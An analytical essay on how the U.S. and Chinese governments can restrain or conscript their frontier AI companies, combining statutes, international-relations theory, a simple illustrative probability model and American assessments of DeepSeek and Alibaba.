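# State control of AI companies in the United States and China: credible pledges and perceived threat

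## What the dilemma says and how each government can act on its AI companies

Private companies, rather than government laboratories, build the most capable AI systems in both the United States and China. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. A *frontier AI company* is a firm that develops the most capable general-purpose models. When the two governments discuss limits on AI, each offers to bind firms it does not own, so each has reason to study how firmly the other controls its companies. A government that can make its companies hold back can keep a promise to do so, but it may also be able to use them for espionage, cyberattack or war. A government with weak control over its companies looks less dangerous, but its promises are less credible.

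Suppose Washington and Beijing each promise that none of their companies will train a model above an agreed level of skill at breaking into computer networks. Beijing has to ask whether Washington can stop OpenAI. If the company could ignore the promise, or challenge it in court and win, the promise would bind only the officials who made it. Beijing also has to ask whether Washington could use OpenAI's existing models against Chinese networks. If Washington proves it is serious by halting a training run overnight with one call to the chief executive, Beijing learns that Washington can enforce the promise. It also learns that the chief executive obeys Washington even when it costs the company a fortune, and it may wonder what else Washington could ask for.

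American officials ask the same questions about DeepSeek, but most start from the opposite assumption, that Beijing can stop a Chinese company if it wants to. They are unsure whether it wants to, and what obedient companies do for it in the meantime.

### The terms

The argument depends on two easily confused powers. The *power to restrain* is a government's ability to make its companies stop, slow down or limit what they build and sell. The *power to conscript* is its ability to use a company's models, data or staff for military, intelligence or coercive purposes. Ordinary regulation often grants only the power to restrain. For example, a health inspector can close a restaurant but cannot order it to cook. The dilemma therefore applies only to the extent that a government able to restrain its AI companies can also conscript them, or that a rival believes it can.

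Belief matters because a rival cannot observe control directly and has to estimate, from statutes, incidents and intelligence, how far companies would obey their government. That estimate, *perceived control*, can be much higher or lower than actual control. Foreigners may fear a law that officials rarely invoke, or fail to notice a quiet understanding between a minister and a founder. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, ranks this kind of misperception as the biggest danger in the subject, with each side taking the other's partial controls as evidence of full militarization.

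*Pledge credibility* is the probability a rival gives that the other government's promise of restraint will hold. It depends on perceived control, on *good faith* (the probability that the government wants to keep its promise), and on *companies' own restraint* (the probability that companies left to themselves would hold back anyway). Control adds little to the credibility of a government that plans to cheat. Perceived threat involves two other probabilities. *Hostile use* is the probability a rival gives that a government would turn obedient companies against the rival, and *private danger* is the probability that companies under no government's direction would harm the rival anyway, for example through a reckless release or a stolen model. *Verification* means checking on a promise without relying on the promiser's word. Good verification would let both sides rely much less on these estimates.

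Foreign governments saw state control of Chinese companies as a threat before the current AI race. In *The State and Capitalism in China*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2023) trace a shift from growth-first state capitalism to "party-state capitalism", in which the Communist Party leads and managing risk comes before growth. The shift blurred the line between state and private firms. They argue that advanced industrial countries responded to this apparent change in control with new investment reviews and export restrictions. The dilemma also depends on a separate claim, that the same control makes Beijing's promises more believable.

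### What Washington can do

No U.S. federal law requires a license to train or release an AI model. According to The Cairo Review, an executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day channel through which companies can give the government access to a model before release. To compel a company, the government has to use statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to mobilize industry for war, is the most forceful of them. Its core provision, *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, allows the president to require companies to put defense contracts ahead of all other work and to impose such contracts on "any person he finds to be capable of their performance". He may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks the national defense requires. Congress added the word "services"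 in 1991, which matters because AI companies mostly sell access to models running on their own machines.

In practice, an agency attaches a rating to its order. A "DX" order takes priority over all the supplier's other orders, and a "DO" order takes priority over ordinary commercial work. A company that refuses a valid order faces criminal penalties, according to the summary by PolicyRisk. On this reading, the Pentagon could place a rated order for the use of a model and be served ahead of commercial customers. The text is much less clear on whether the Pentagon could make a company build something it does not offer, such as a version of the model without its safeguards.

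The priority power excludes contracts of employment, so the president cannot use it to draft researchers. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must first find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes.

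The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to enforcing a promise of restraint. Its priority provision does not let the president forbid a company to train a model. He might deprive a training run of computing power by allocating data-center capacity to defense work, but that would be a clumsy way to enforce a treaty, and Beijing would see the United States complying by moving computing power to its military. The Biden administration used the act more mildly in 2023, to require developers to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. Such reports show a government what its companies are doing, which helps it restrain or conscript them, though reporting alone does not accomplish either.

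A rival also has to judge how long the act will last and how broadly presidents will interpret it. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes it as a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention, with a definition of national defense that administrations of both parties keep broadening. But most of its powers are authorized only for short periods. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and the stopgap law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved their expiry only from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The president signed that law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A House bill would extend the powers to 2031 and limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The responsible House committee approved it 41 to 0, according to the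 Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The emergency condition would be a modest check, since the president declares national emergencies himself.

Emergency economic powers mainly cover a company's foreign dealings. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and then block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president could use this power to cut an AI company off from foreign customers, investors or suppliers, but it gives him no obvious control over an American firm that trains a model in the United States with American money. Congress also exempted "informational materials" from the act, and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

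Export controls are similar. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends software or technology abroad, or shares it with some foreign nationals inside the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended licensing to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule. Such controls restrict where a model can go but not whether a company can build it.

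Washington is also a very large customer. Companies agree to do classified work through contracts, and the Pentagon can shut a supplier out of defense business by designating it a supply-chain risk, as it did to Anthropic in early 2026 in a dispute over limits on military use. A designation belongs with the powers of conscription because it penalizes refusal, even though it does not directly compel a company to do anything.

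Washington can also restrain a company without a licensing law. In mid-2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the publicly available version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because it believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The Cairo Review found no settled answer on who has authority to delay or restrict a frontier model; cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have worked out a process as they went. A foreign government therefore has no statute from which to predict when Washington will act, and Washington would find it hard to offer an improvised power as a guarantee.

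### What Beijing can do

The Chinese provision that foreigners cite most is Article 7 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017). It requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. The state promises to protect those who help. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies ask organizations and citizens for necessary support. The current version of the law dates from April 27, 2018, according to China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China* (2018).

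Article 7 applies broadly, and several agencies may call on those it covers. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* observes that the law does not name China's intelligence services, but Article 5 identifies them by type: the state security organs and the intelligence bodies of the police and the military. A request to an AI company could therefore come from the armed forces as well as from civilian agencies. The phrase "in accordance with the law" could limit the duty, but the state that makes the request also decides how much it does so in practice. Article 7 is almost purely a conscription power, since it contains no power to order a company to stop doing anything.

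The Counterespionage Law imposes a narrower duty. Article 41, as published in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), requires logistics firms, telecommunications operators and internet service providers to give "necessary support and assistance" when a state security organ investigates espionage. A company that runs a public chatbot plausibly counts as an internet service provider. But the duty applies to investigations and gives the state no general claim on the company's engineers.

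Beijing can also act from inside a company. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organization wherever three or more full members work, and the Company Law requires companies to accommodate the organization's activities. In a private company, the party committee has no formal right to run the business. Its job is to bring the party's policies into the company and monitor the company's compliance with the law. Its influence depends on who sits on it, and a committee that includes senior managers can shape decisions without issuing orders.

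Special state shares are more formal. In 2021 an investment vehicle with ties to the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. The stake is financially trivial, but the seat lets the state influence decisions and see what happens inside the company. The best-known stakes are in media and platform businesses, where the original concern was content. A state-appointed director can object to a product, but can also propose a partnership with the security services.

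Model registration is closer to conventional regulation. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. The rules exempt models not offered to the public. Beijing must also approve exports of listed technologies, and it reviews foreign investment on security grounds. In 2026 it tightened its controls on AI companies' staff and capital.

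With these powers, The Cairo Review argues, Beijing has little need to seize a laboratory. The essay prefers the term "state steering", and adds procurement, allocation of computing power and administrative guidance to the list of instruments. It also identifies a limit that appears in no statute. Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but a laboratory that loses its best researchers, or starts working to please the officials it reports to, may fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. A rival who estimates hostile use from Article 7 alone will miss this drawback, though it is smaller when the state wants only a copy of a finished model.

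### Which levers restrain and which conscript

| Lever | Power to restrain | Power to conscript |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| Defense Production Act priority orders | Indirect, by diverting computing capacity | Yes |
| Emergency economic powers | Yes, where a foreign interest is involved | No |
| Export controls | Yes, for transfers to foreigners | No |
| Procurement and security designations | Weak | Yes, by inducement and pressure |
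| **China** | | |
| National Intelligence Law, Article 7 | No | Yes |
| Counterespionage Law, Article 41 | No | Yes, in espionage investigations |
| Party committees | Yes | Yes |
| Special state shares | Yes | Yes |
| Model registration | Yes, for public release | No |
| Export and investment approval | Yes, for technology transfers and deals | No |

The entries reflect the rules as written, and several change once officials have discretion. A regulator who can refuse an export license can also delay the application until the company agrees to help with something else. A filing office can delay a chatbot's filing in the same way. Formally these levers only restrain, but a company that depends on many approvals has a reason to agree to requests it could legally refuse. The fewer grounds officials have for refusal, and the easier it is to appeal, the closer a lever stays to the health inspector's.

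The powers in the table leave a gap in enforcing the promise about network-attacking models, because none of those that purely restrain companies covers a training run that a company conducts at home and keeps to itself. American export controls apply when the model leaves the country, and Chinese registration applies when the public gets to use it. Beijing could still stop the run through a party committee, a state director or a phone call, but it could use the same channels to ask for the model. Washington could press a company in private, as it seems to have done over Fable 5, or ask Congress for a new law. A narrow licensing statute with published criteria and judicial review would let it restrain companies while adding comparatively little power to conscript them. China already has the means to restrain companies, but a foreign observer can't easily tell whether it is using them to stop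 a company or to make use of it.

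## Theory: when control makes pledges credible and when it makes companies threatening

The simplest case of state strength that both reassures and alarms people involves a government and its own citizens. *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast 1995) describes the fundamental political dilemma of an economic system, which is that a government strong enough to enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate wealth. Weingast's remedy is limited government, meaning institutions that credibly commit the state to honoring economic and political rights. He studies how such institutions arose in England and the United States, and he gives a critical role to federalism, the division of authority between a central government and regional ones.

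Much of this applies to AI companies, but a strong government both protects and endangers Weingast's citizens, and many of them can vote, sue or move their money if it abuses its strength. A foreign government has few such remedies. It can study the institutions that limit its rival but cannot help enforce them. AI companies are more like Weingast's citizens, since they too have reason to fear a state that can commandeer their models. They and the foreign rival therefore share an interest in limits on conscription.

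Federalism works less well as a remedy here because dividing authority makes confiscation harder but also increases the number of people whose cooperation a government needs to keep a promise to a foreign government.

### Why a promise needs control

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables. At one they bargain with foreign governments, and at the other with the legislators, agencies and interest groups whose consent they need at home. Putnam separates two ways a government can break an agreement. In voluntary defection, it breaks the agreement because it benefits from doing so. In involuntary defection, it wants to keep the agreement but can't, because someone at home refuses to consent.

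For Putnam, domestic consent includes more than a vote in the Senate. If a debtor government agrees to an austerity program with the International Monetary Fund and the labor unions withhold their cooperation, he counts that as a failure to ratify. By the same reasoning, an AI company that ignores a promised limit, or persuades a court to suspend it, has refused to ratify the treaty, even though the company is not a party to it. Autocracies can have the problem too. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, where the prevailing reading of the constitution gave the military a special say over the London Naval Treaty. Chinese leaders may likewise need the cooperation of ministries, local governments and company founders, even if they can punish anyone who refuses.

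Governments that trust each other's intentions can still fail to reach a deal if they doubt each other's ability to keep their promises. Between 1985 and 1987 the Germans feared that the Reagan administration would be politically unable to cut the American budget deficit, even if the president sincerely promised to. There was a similar worry at the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Congressional opponents had blocked that step under Nixon and Ford and were still blocking it. Carter told reporters that "each of us has been careful not to promise more than he can deliver". Germany and Japan carried out their parts of the bargain first, and irreversibly, which gave Carter a strong incentive to renege. He kept the promise anyway, ordering gradual decontrol through administrative action. The US government has no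 comparable power today to stop a private training run.

Weak control can also help a negotiator. A government that decides to cheat can blame its domestic opponents, and Putnam warns that outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it chose to break the agreement or was unable to keep it. A negotiator can also get better terms by claiming that people at home would reject anything less. Washington therefore has a motive to exaggerate the independence of OpenAI or Anthropic while it negotiates a limit, and to understate it once it wants Beijing to believe that the limit will hold.

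Putnam covers only half of the dilemma, though. In his theory, a leader who can bring everyone at home into line has a weaker bargaining position, because the other side knows that he could accept worse terms and pushes him harder. Foreign governments in this theory do not fear the domestic groups themselves. Putnam is suspicious of "state strength" as an explanation because it is hard to measure, invites circular reasoning and cannot explain why a government succeeds on one issue and fails on another. Any single figure for perceived control is suspect for the same reasons.

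Weak control is more dangerous when the people who are not controlled are armed. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), a study of why threats between states succeed or fail, gives an example from 1757. British officers surrendered Fort William Henry to the French general Montcalm and prepared to march its garrison of 2,300 to another fort. France's Native allies, who had traveled hundreds of miles to fight and whose only pay was plunder, attacked the retreating columns and caused dozens of casualties. The French had not meant to deceive the British, but their allies did not accept the surrender terms and the French could not enforce them.

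Pauly's remedy is "managing spoilers", in which a government shows that it alone will decide whether to inflict or withhold harm. He adds that a government that intends to do harm has little interest in paying to control spoilers. The same logic may apply to AI companies. A government that halts a profitable training run shows that it can, and because it bears some of the cost, it also gives some evidence that it intends to keep its promise.

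### Why control alarms a rival

Governments often tighten their control of companies for domestic reasons. In *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2022) explain the foreign reaction to China's tighter control as a security dilemma. Usually, this means that one state arms itself to feel safer, its neighbors feel less safe and arm in turn, and the first state ends up worse off. Pearson and colleagues argue that domestic economic policy can set off the same spiral. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and again after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance, the Communist Party tightened its control of companies to protect its own rule. Eight laws passed between 2014 and 2021 gave companies national security roles. The Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015, for example, requires telecommunications and internet companies to help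 state organs with decryption in terrorism investigations.

Foreign governments treated the blurred line between state and company as a danger in itself. The article traces their reaction through semiconductors. In 2015 the US committee that screens foreign investment approved the sale of the chip designer Integrated Silicon Solution to a consortium of Chinese local government funds. A year later President Obama blocked the sale of the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip machinery, and the Treasury cited the Chinese government money behind the bid. In 2018 Congress extended screening to some minority stakes. Chinese investment in American technology then fell almost to zero. Beijing had tried to make itself safer but lost access to technology it wanted as a result, and Xi Jinping remarked that self-reliance was "not a bad thing".

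The timing fits their explanation, but Chinese companies were also becoming more capable in those years, so it is difficult to separate fear of control from fear of capability. Pearson and colleagues argue that business lobbying does not explain the backlash because American companies mostly opposed cutting ties. Their answer to the view that an established power always resists a rising one is weaker. They admit that their evidence is consistent with that view, but reply that it gives no reason to expect the conflict to center on companies. They limit their claim mainly to rich countries and to large companies in strategic sectors or with both civilian and military uses. Frontier AI companies meet that description. But Pearson and colleagues study control as a source of fear and do not examine whether it made Beijing's promises more believable to anyone.

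Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power can also make a government's promises less credible. A government that makes demands under threat has to convince its target that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will not. Greater power makes the threat more believable and the assurance less so, because a strong state can always make another demand.

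They tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. In the story, China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more. On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority raised belief in China's threat by about 0.4 points and lowered belief in its assurance by about 0.2. A record of keeping the bargain raised belief in the assurance by about a third of a point and had no detectable effect on belief in the threat. It also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand. A survey of the public is weak evidence about officials,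 although respondents who most resembled policymakers answered similarly.

The effect of China's record is the most useful result for understanding AI companies, because it shows that people can change their minds about a state's promises without changing their minds about its threats. The effect of power is harder to apply to AI companies. Cebul and colleagues measure one state's military strength against another's, whereas perceived control is about a state's power over its own companies. They find that strength makes a promise less believable, while the AI dilemma assumes that control makes it more so. Both can be true, because a state can break a promise either because it is unwilling to keep it or because it is unable to. Respondents had no reason to doubt that China could hold back its own navy, so they only had to judge whether it would. A government that promises restraint by private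 companies also has to persuade its rival that it can make them comply.

Pauly's "assurance dilemma" arises when one government coerces another. Whatever the coercing government does to make its threat believable weakens its assurance that compliance will avert the punishment. That government intends to frighten its target. Washington and Beijing do not need to frighten each other to promise restraint, so any fear caused by their control of AI companies is an unwanted by-product. Pauly explicitly excludes messages between adversaries that amount to "I mean you no harm", and a pledge about AI companies is close to such a message.

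Washington would face the dilemma Pauly describes if it offered to lift its controls on chip exports in return for Chinese limits on AI. It would have to persuade Beijing that the controls would stay if China refused and end if China agreed. Beijing might well doubt that they would end, because, as Pauly recalls, Congress restricted the president's ability to lift sanctions on Russia in 2017.

### A model with invented numbers

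A small model helps to show when control produces both effects at once. All the numbers in it are inventions, chosen for easy arithmetic.

Let *c* be perceived control, which here means the probability, in the rival's eyes, that companies will do what their government tells them. If they obey, the promise holds as long as the government wants to keep it, and the rival gives that a probability *w* (good faith). If they do not obey, the promise holds only if the companies would have held back anyway, with probability *f* (companies' own restraint). Weighting each possibility by its likelihood gives

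credibility = *cw* + (1 − *c*)*f*

Perceived threat works the same way. Obedient companies harm the rival if the government turns them against it, with probability *u* (hostile use). Companies that nobody directs harm it with probability *g* (private danger). So

threat = *cu* + (1 − *c*)*g*

Suppose *w* = 0.7, *f* = 0.2, *u* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.1. This rival thinks the government is probably sincere and the companies would probably race ahead if left alone. It also thinks the government is more likely than the companies to harm it. If perceived control is 0.3, credibility is 0.21 + 0.14 = 0.35 and threat is 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.19. If perceived control rises to 0.9, both nearly double, credibility to 0.63 + 0.02 = 0.65 and threat to 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37.

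Rearranging the formulas shows why:

credibility = *f* + *c*(*w* − *f*)

threat = *g* + *c*(*u* − *g*)

Control raises credibility only if *w* is greater than *f*, meaning the rival trusts the government more than the companies to hold back. It raises threat only if *u* is greater than *g*, meaning the rival fears the government's use of the companies more than it fears the companies acting alone. The dilemma arises only if both conditions hold. The table shows the effect of raising perceived control from 0.3 to 0.9 under each combination. The companies' own restraint, *f*, stays at 0.2, while *w* is 0.7 for a sincere government and 0.1 for an insincere one. Where the government is the greater danger, *u* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.1, and these values are swapped where the companies are.

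| What the rival believes | Credibility | Threat | Effect of more control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sincere, and a greater danger than companies alone (*w* > *f*, *u* > *g*) | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.19 to 0.37 | Both rise: the dilemma |
| Government sincere, and a smaller danger than companies alone (*w* > *f*, *u* < *g*) | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.31 to 0.13 | Better on both counts |
| Government insincere, and a greater danger than companies alone (*w* < *f*, *u* > *g*) | 0.17 to 0.11 | 0.19 to 0.37 | Worse on both counts |
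| Government insincere, and a smaller danger than companies alone (*w* < *f*, *u* < *g*) | 0.17 to 0.11 | 0.31 to 0.13 | Both fall: the dilemma in reverse |

A rival that trusts the government and worries mainly about reckless releases or stolen models will welcome state control of its AI companies without reservation. For example, two governments that feared criminals with AI more than they feared each other would each want the other to tighten control of its AI companies.

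A rival that thinks the government is acting in bad faith will see its control over companies only as a harm. Suppose a company has decided for its own reasons not to build a model that can break into computer networks. A government that plans to break its treaty can order the company to build one, and the more firmly it controls the company, the more likely the company is to comply. Each sign of obedience then makes the pledge less credible and the threat greater. Such a rival would prefer the companies to be independent, so it faces no dilemma.

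It is harder to think of a real example where more state control makes pledges less credible and companies less threatening. The government would have to be eager to win the AI race but unwilling to attack anyone, and its companies would have to be cautious about which models they train but bad at securing them. More control would then reduce leaks but make a promise of restraint harder to believe.

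Control reduces a pledge's credibility only when the government is less likely to hold back than its companies are. Companies in a commercial race may be very unlikely to hold back, so the government's bad faith has to be quite severe before this happens. An American who sees a 30 percent chance that Beijing is sincere and a 20 percent chance that Chinese companies would stop unprompted should still find a Chinese promise slightly more credible with control than without it. But even complete control could raise credibility only to 30 percent, because it removes doubts about Beijing's ability to keep the promise, not about its intentions.

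The conditions for the dilemma may also be rarer than the table suggests, because beliefs about a government tend to be correlated. Cebul and colleagues allow that a judgment about a state's integrity can affect belief in both its threats and its promises. Similarly, a rival that thinks a government lies about its promises will probably also suspect it of hostile use of AI. If people saw governments as simply good or bad, control would look either welcome or alarming, and there would be no dilemma. The dilemma arises only when a rival trusts the government on this particular promise but distrusts it more generally. Governments often see each other this way. A government may sincerely want a limit on the next generation of models, because it fears accidents or losing the race, and still use the models it already has for espionage.

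Control also changes who is responsible when a promise fails. With the first set of numbers and perceived control of 0.3, the chance of a broken promise is 0.65. Of that, 0.09 comes from the government deciding to break it (0.3 × 0.3) and 0.56 from companies disobeying (0.7 × 0.8). With perceived control of 0.9, the total falls to 0.35, with 0.27 from the government's own decision and 0.08 from disobedience. The share of the risk that comes from government decisions rises from about 14 percent to about 77 percent. A rival that caught a tightly controlled company breaking the limit would have good reason to assume that the government had ordered it, and might retaliate more severely than it would against a company acting on its own.

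A government with weak control over its companies can more plausibly claim what Putnam calls involuntary defection, meaning that it broke a promise because it was unable to keep it. The rival should not accept this claim too readily. If the companies' behavior does not depend on what the government wants, then in three out of ten cases where they disobey and go ahead, the government did not want to keep the promise either.

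### Restraining without conscripting

The model so far treats two different powers as one number. Now let *r* be the perceived power to restrain and *k* the perceived power to conscript. A promise of restraint only requires companies to stop, so credibility depends on *r*. Hostile use requires the government to turn companies to its own ends, so it depends on *k*. Private danger comes from companies that the government cannot hold back, so it depends on *r* again:

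credibility = *rw* + (1 − *r*)*f*

threat = *ku* + (1 − *r*)*g*

If *r* and *k* are equal, these are the earlier formulas. The results change a great deal when they differ. With the same beliefs as before, a government with *r* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.3 has a credibility of 0.65 and a threat of 0.13. Its promise is as believable as that of the government with perceived control of 0.9, and it looks less dangerous even than the one with perceived control of 0.3, whose threat was 0.19. If the numbers are swapped, so that *r* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.9, credibility is 0.35 and threat is 0.43. That is the worst position of all, since the government can use its companies but cannot stop them. (Now that the two powers differ, the threat formula double-counts cases in which both kinds of harm occur. If the two are independent, correcting for this lowers 0.43 to about 0.40 and leaves 0.13 almost unchanged.)

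With these numbers, each additional 0.1 of restraining power increases credibility by 0.05 and reduces the threat by 0.01. Each additional 0.1 of conscripting power increases the threat by 0.04 and does not change credibility. A government that could strengthen only its restraining power would therefore face no trade-off between credibility and threat.

In practice, some of the power to restrain companies carries over into power to conscript them, as when an official delays an approval to extract a favor. Suppose each unit of restraining power brings *s* units of conscripting power. The threat then changes by *su* − *g* for each added unit of restraining power, so it rises only if *s* is greater than *g*/*u*. With *g* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.4, a new power to restrain would make the government look more dangerous only if more than a quarter of it carried over into conscription. The threshold would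 be higher if the rival feared private companies more.

Judged by statute alone, the United States is close to the worst position, because the Defense Production Act gives the government some power to conscript AI companies and no statute lets it stop a training run. Courts, contracts and company resistance limit how far a president could push the power to conscript, but they don't give the government the power to stop a run. A narrow licensing law would raise *r* far more than *k*. It would also follow the spirit of Weingast's remedy, which keeps the state strong enough to enforce rules while limiting its ability to take property.

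China has the opposite problem, because the same authorities often hold both the power to stop a company and the power to use it. A foreign official who sees Beijing stop a company may therefore assume that Beijing could just as easily have used it, which amounts to setting *s* close to 1.

A good record works differently from a legal limit. If Beijing repeatedly stopped companies over many years and no evidence appeared that it had turned them against foreigners, a rival might lower its estimate of *u*, the probability of hostile use, but not of *k*, because the power would still be there. Roughly in line with this, Cebul and colleagues found that a reputation for restraint raised confidence in China's assurance without weakening its threat. A government can pass a law before it has a record, but a rival has to believe the courts will apply it.

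### What the formulas leave out

The formulas do not include verification. Inspectors who counted chips or monitored training runs would reduce the need for such estimates. They might also increase good faith, because a government under inspection has more to lose by cheating. Verification would reduce the threat less, because checking a model's size reveals little about how its owner uses it, and inspection can expose secrets that both sides want to protect.

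They also leave out how much harm each danger would do, which can reverse a result. With *u* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.1, the rival thinks hostile use by the government is four times as likely as harm from undirected companies. If it also thinks a reckless release would do five times as much damage as a state operation, the expected harm from undirected companies is greater (0.1 × 5 = 0.5, against 0.4), and more control makes the rival feel safer. Differences in capability matter for the same reason. A government with complete control over companies that are two years behind may worry its rival less than one with loose control over the leading companies.

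The numbers also do not reflect changes in government over time. Pauly points out that an approaching election can raise doubts about whether the next government will honor a bargain. An American promise may thus lose credibility as a presidential term runs out, even if Washington's power over companies stays the same. A long relationship can make promises more credible because, as Putnam notes, governments are much less tempted to cheat when they expect to deal with each other again.

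The model also takes perceived control as given, although governments try to influence it. A government that wants its promise believed may have its companies make a show of obedience, and one that wants its companies to look harmless may stage a quarrel with them. A rival that knows this will discount both, though only experiments can show how people interpret such displays. Companies that want foreign customers also have reason to look independent, whatever their relations with officials, so even open defiance of a ministry may not much lower a careful rival's estimate of control.

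## How American officials and analysts read Beijing's control of Chinese AI companies

American officials' warnings, blacklists and purchasing bans show what they believe about Beijing's control over its AI companies, though they do not publish estimates of it. Most of these documents are about hostile use. Some concern harm that Chinese companies could do without orders from Beijing. Few address whether the control that alarms officials would also make a Chinese promise easier to believe.

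### Fear of what Beijing could ask for

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 for R1, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American models. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, soon said that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data, and his Republican colleague Darin LaHood called it "a CCP company", according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

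That April, the House Select Committee on China made a longer case in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, released jointly by its Republican chairman and senior Democrat. The report's findings on ownership do not support LaHood. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls DeepSeek through a partnership that holds 99 percent of it, and the committee linked $420 million of early funding to his investment firm, High-Flyer. The committee instead tied DeepSeek to the state through its handling of data and its login page. DeepSeek sends users' chats and a record of how they type to servers in China, where the National Intelligence Law and similar laws require companies to share data with the authorities. The login page contained code linking it to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company.

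The committee admitted that the extent of the data transmission was "unconfirmed", and it described no case in which Beijing had asked DeepSeek for the data. It argued that because outsiders could not see how much control the state exercised, DeepSeek's outputs "must be assumed to serve Beijing's strategic interests". That rule is sensible for deciding whether to allow an app on a government phone, but it works badly as an estimate of perceived control because nothing DeepSeek did could lower the estimate.

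Censorship is better evidence because anyone can observe it. The committee cited a report that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85 percent of cases, as Chinese law requires. This makes the product worse for foreign customers, so it is a sign that the company obeys the state. But it most directly demonstrates the state's power to restrain, since the state forbade certain answers and the company stopped giving them. The committee took it as evidence that the state had conscripted the company, and called DeepSeek "a digital enforcer of the CCP". It had some reason to think so, because a chatbot that repeats party positions to Americans is useful to the party abroad, even if officials wrote the rule with Chinese users in mind.

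The Department of Homeland Security worded its concern more carefully. In an order dated July 2026 and published in October, it told civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the department described DeepSeek as "privately-owned" and based its concern on Chinese law, which gives the government's cyber and intelligence arms broad authority to enter private companies' systems. The department said prompts from federal employees "may" reach China and "could" yield intelligence. Because this concern is about Beijing's power to compel companies to cooperate, it would hold even if Beijing had never used that power and DeepSeek objected to it.

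The argument is stronger for an app that runs on servers in China than for the models, which anyone can download and run elsewhere. Microsoft offers R1 on its own cloud, and Amazon's cloud business began selling access to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in October, according to People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). People who use those copies send their data to an American company. The order nevertheless covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, and the department warned that the models themselves might contain malware. Beijing could exploit such a flaw only if it had reached the engineers before the release.

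In June 2026 the Pentagon named Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD as Chinese military companies, on a list that now has 188 entries. The law behind the list covers companies that the army owns or directs, but also those that contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of joining its civilian and defense industries, so the army doesn't necessarily control a listed company. Listing keeps a company out of American defense contracts and discourages investors. Asia Times reports that Alibaba and the drug-research company WuXi AppTec responded that they operate independently of the Chinese military. The Chinese Embassy accused Washington of using national security as a pretext for discrimination.

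Alibaba also faces an unusually specific accusation of hostile use. According to Asia Times, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 on a declassified White House memo, which alleged that Alibaba gives the Chinese military access to customers' payment records and internet addresses. The memo also alleged that Alibaba employees had told the military about unpatched software flaws. Alibaba called the accusations a malicious public relations effort. If the memo is right, hostile use has already happened, but outsiders can't check the secret intelligence behind it. There is also evidence that Alibaba did not habitually put the state first. In 2021 its cloud division told the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, about a severe flaw, and Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with the division because it had not told them promptly.

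### Harm without an order

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, separates hostile use from other dangers more clearly than Congress does. Its *Red Lines* (2026) uses "state instrumentalization" for the party's direct use of AI systems and "proliferation and dependency" for the spread of Chinese models through free downloads and low prices. It argues that proliferation creates risks "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". For example, agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is private danger as the model defines it, although CNAS also counts the leverage Beijing gains when other countries depend on Chinese systems.

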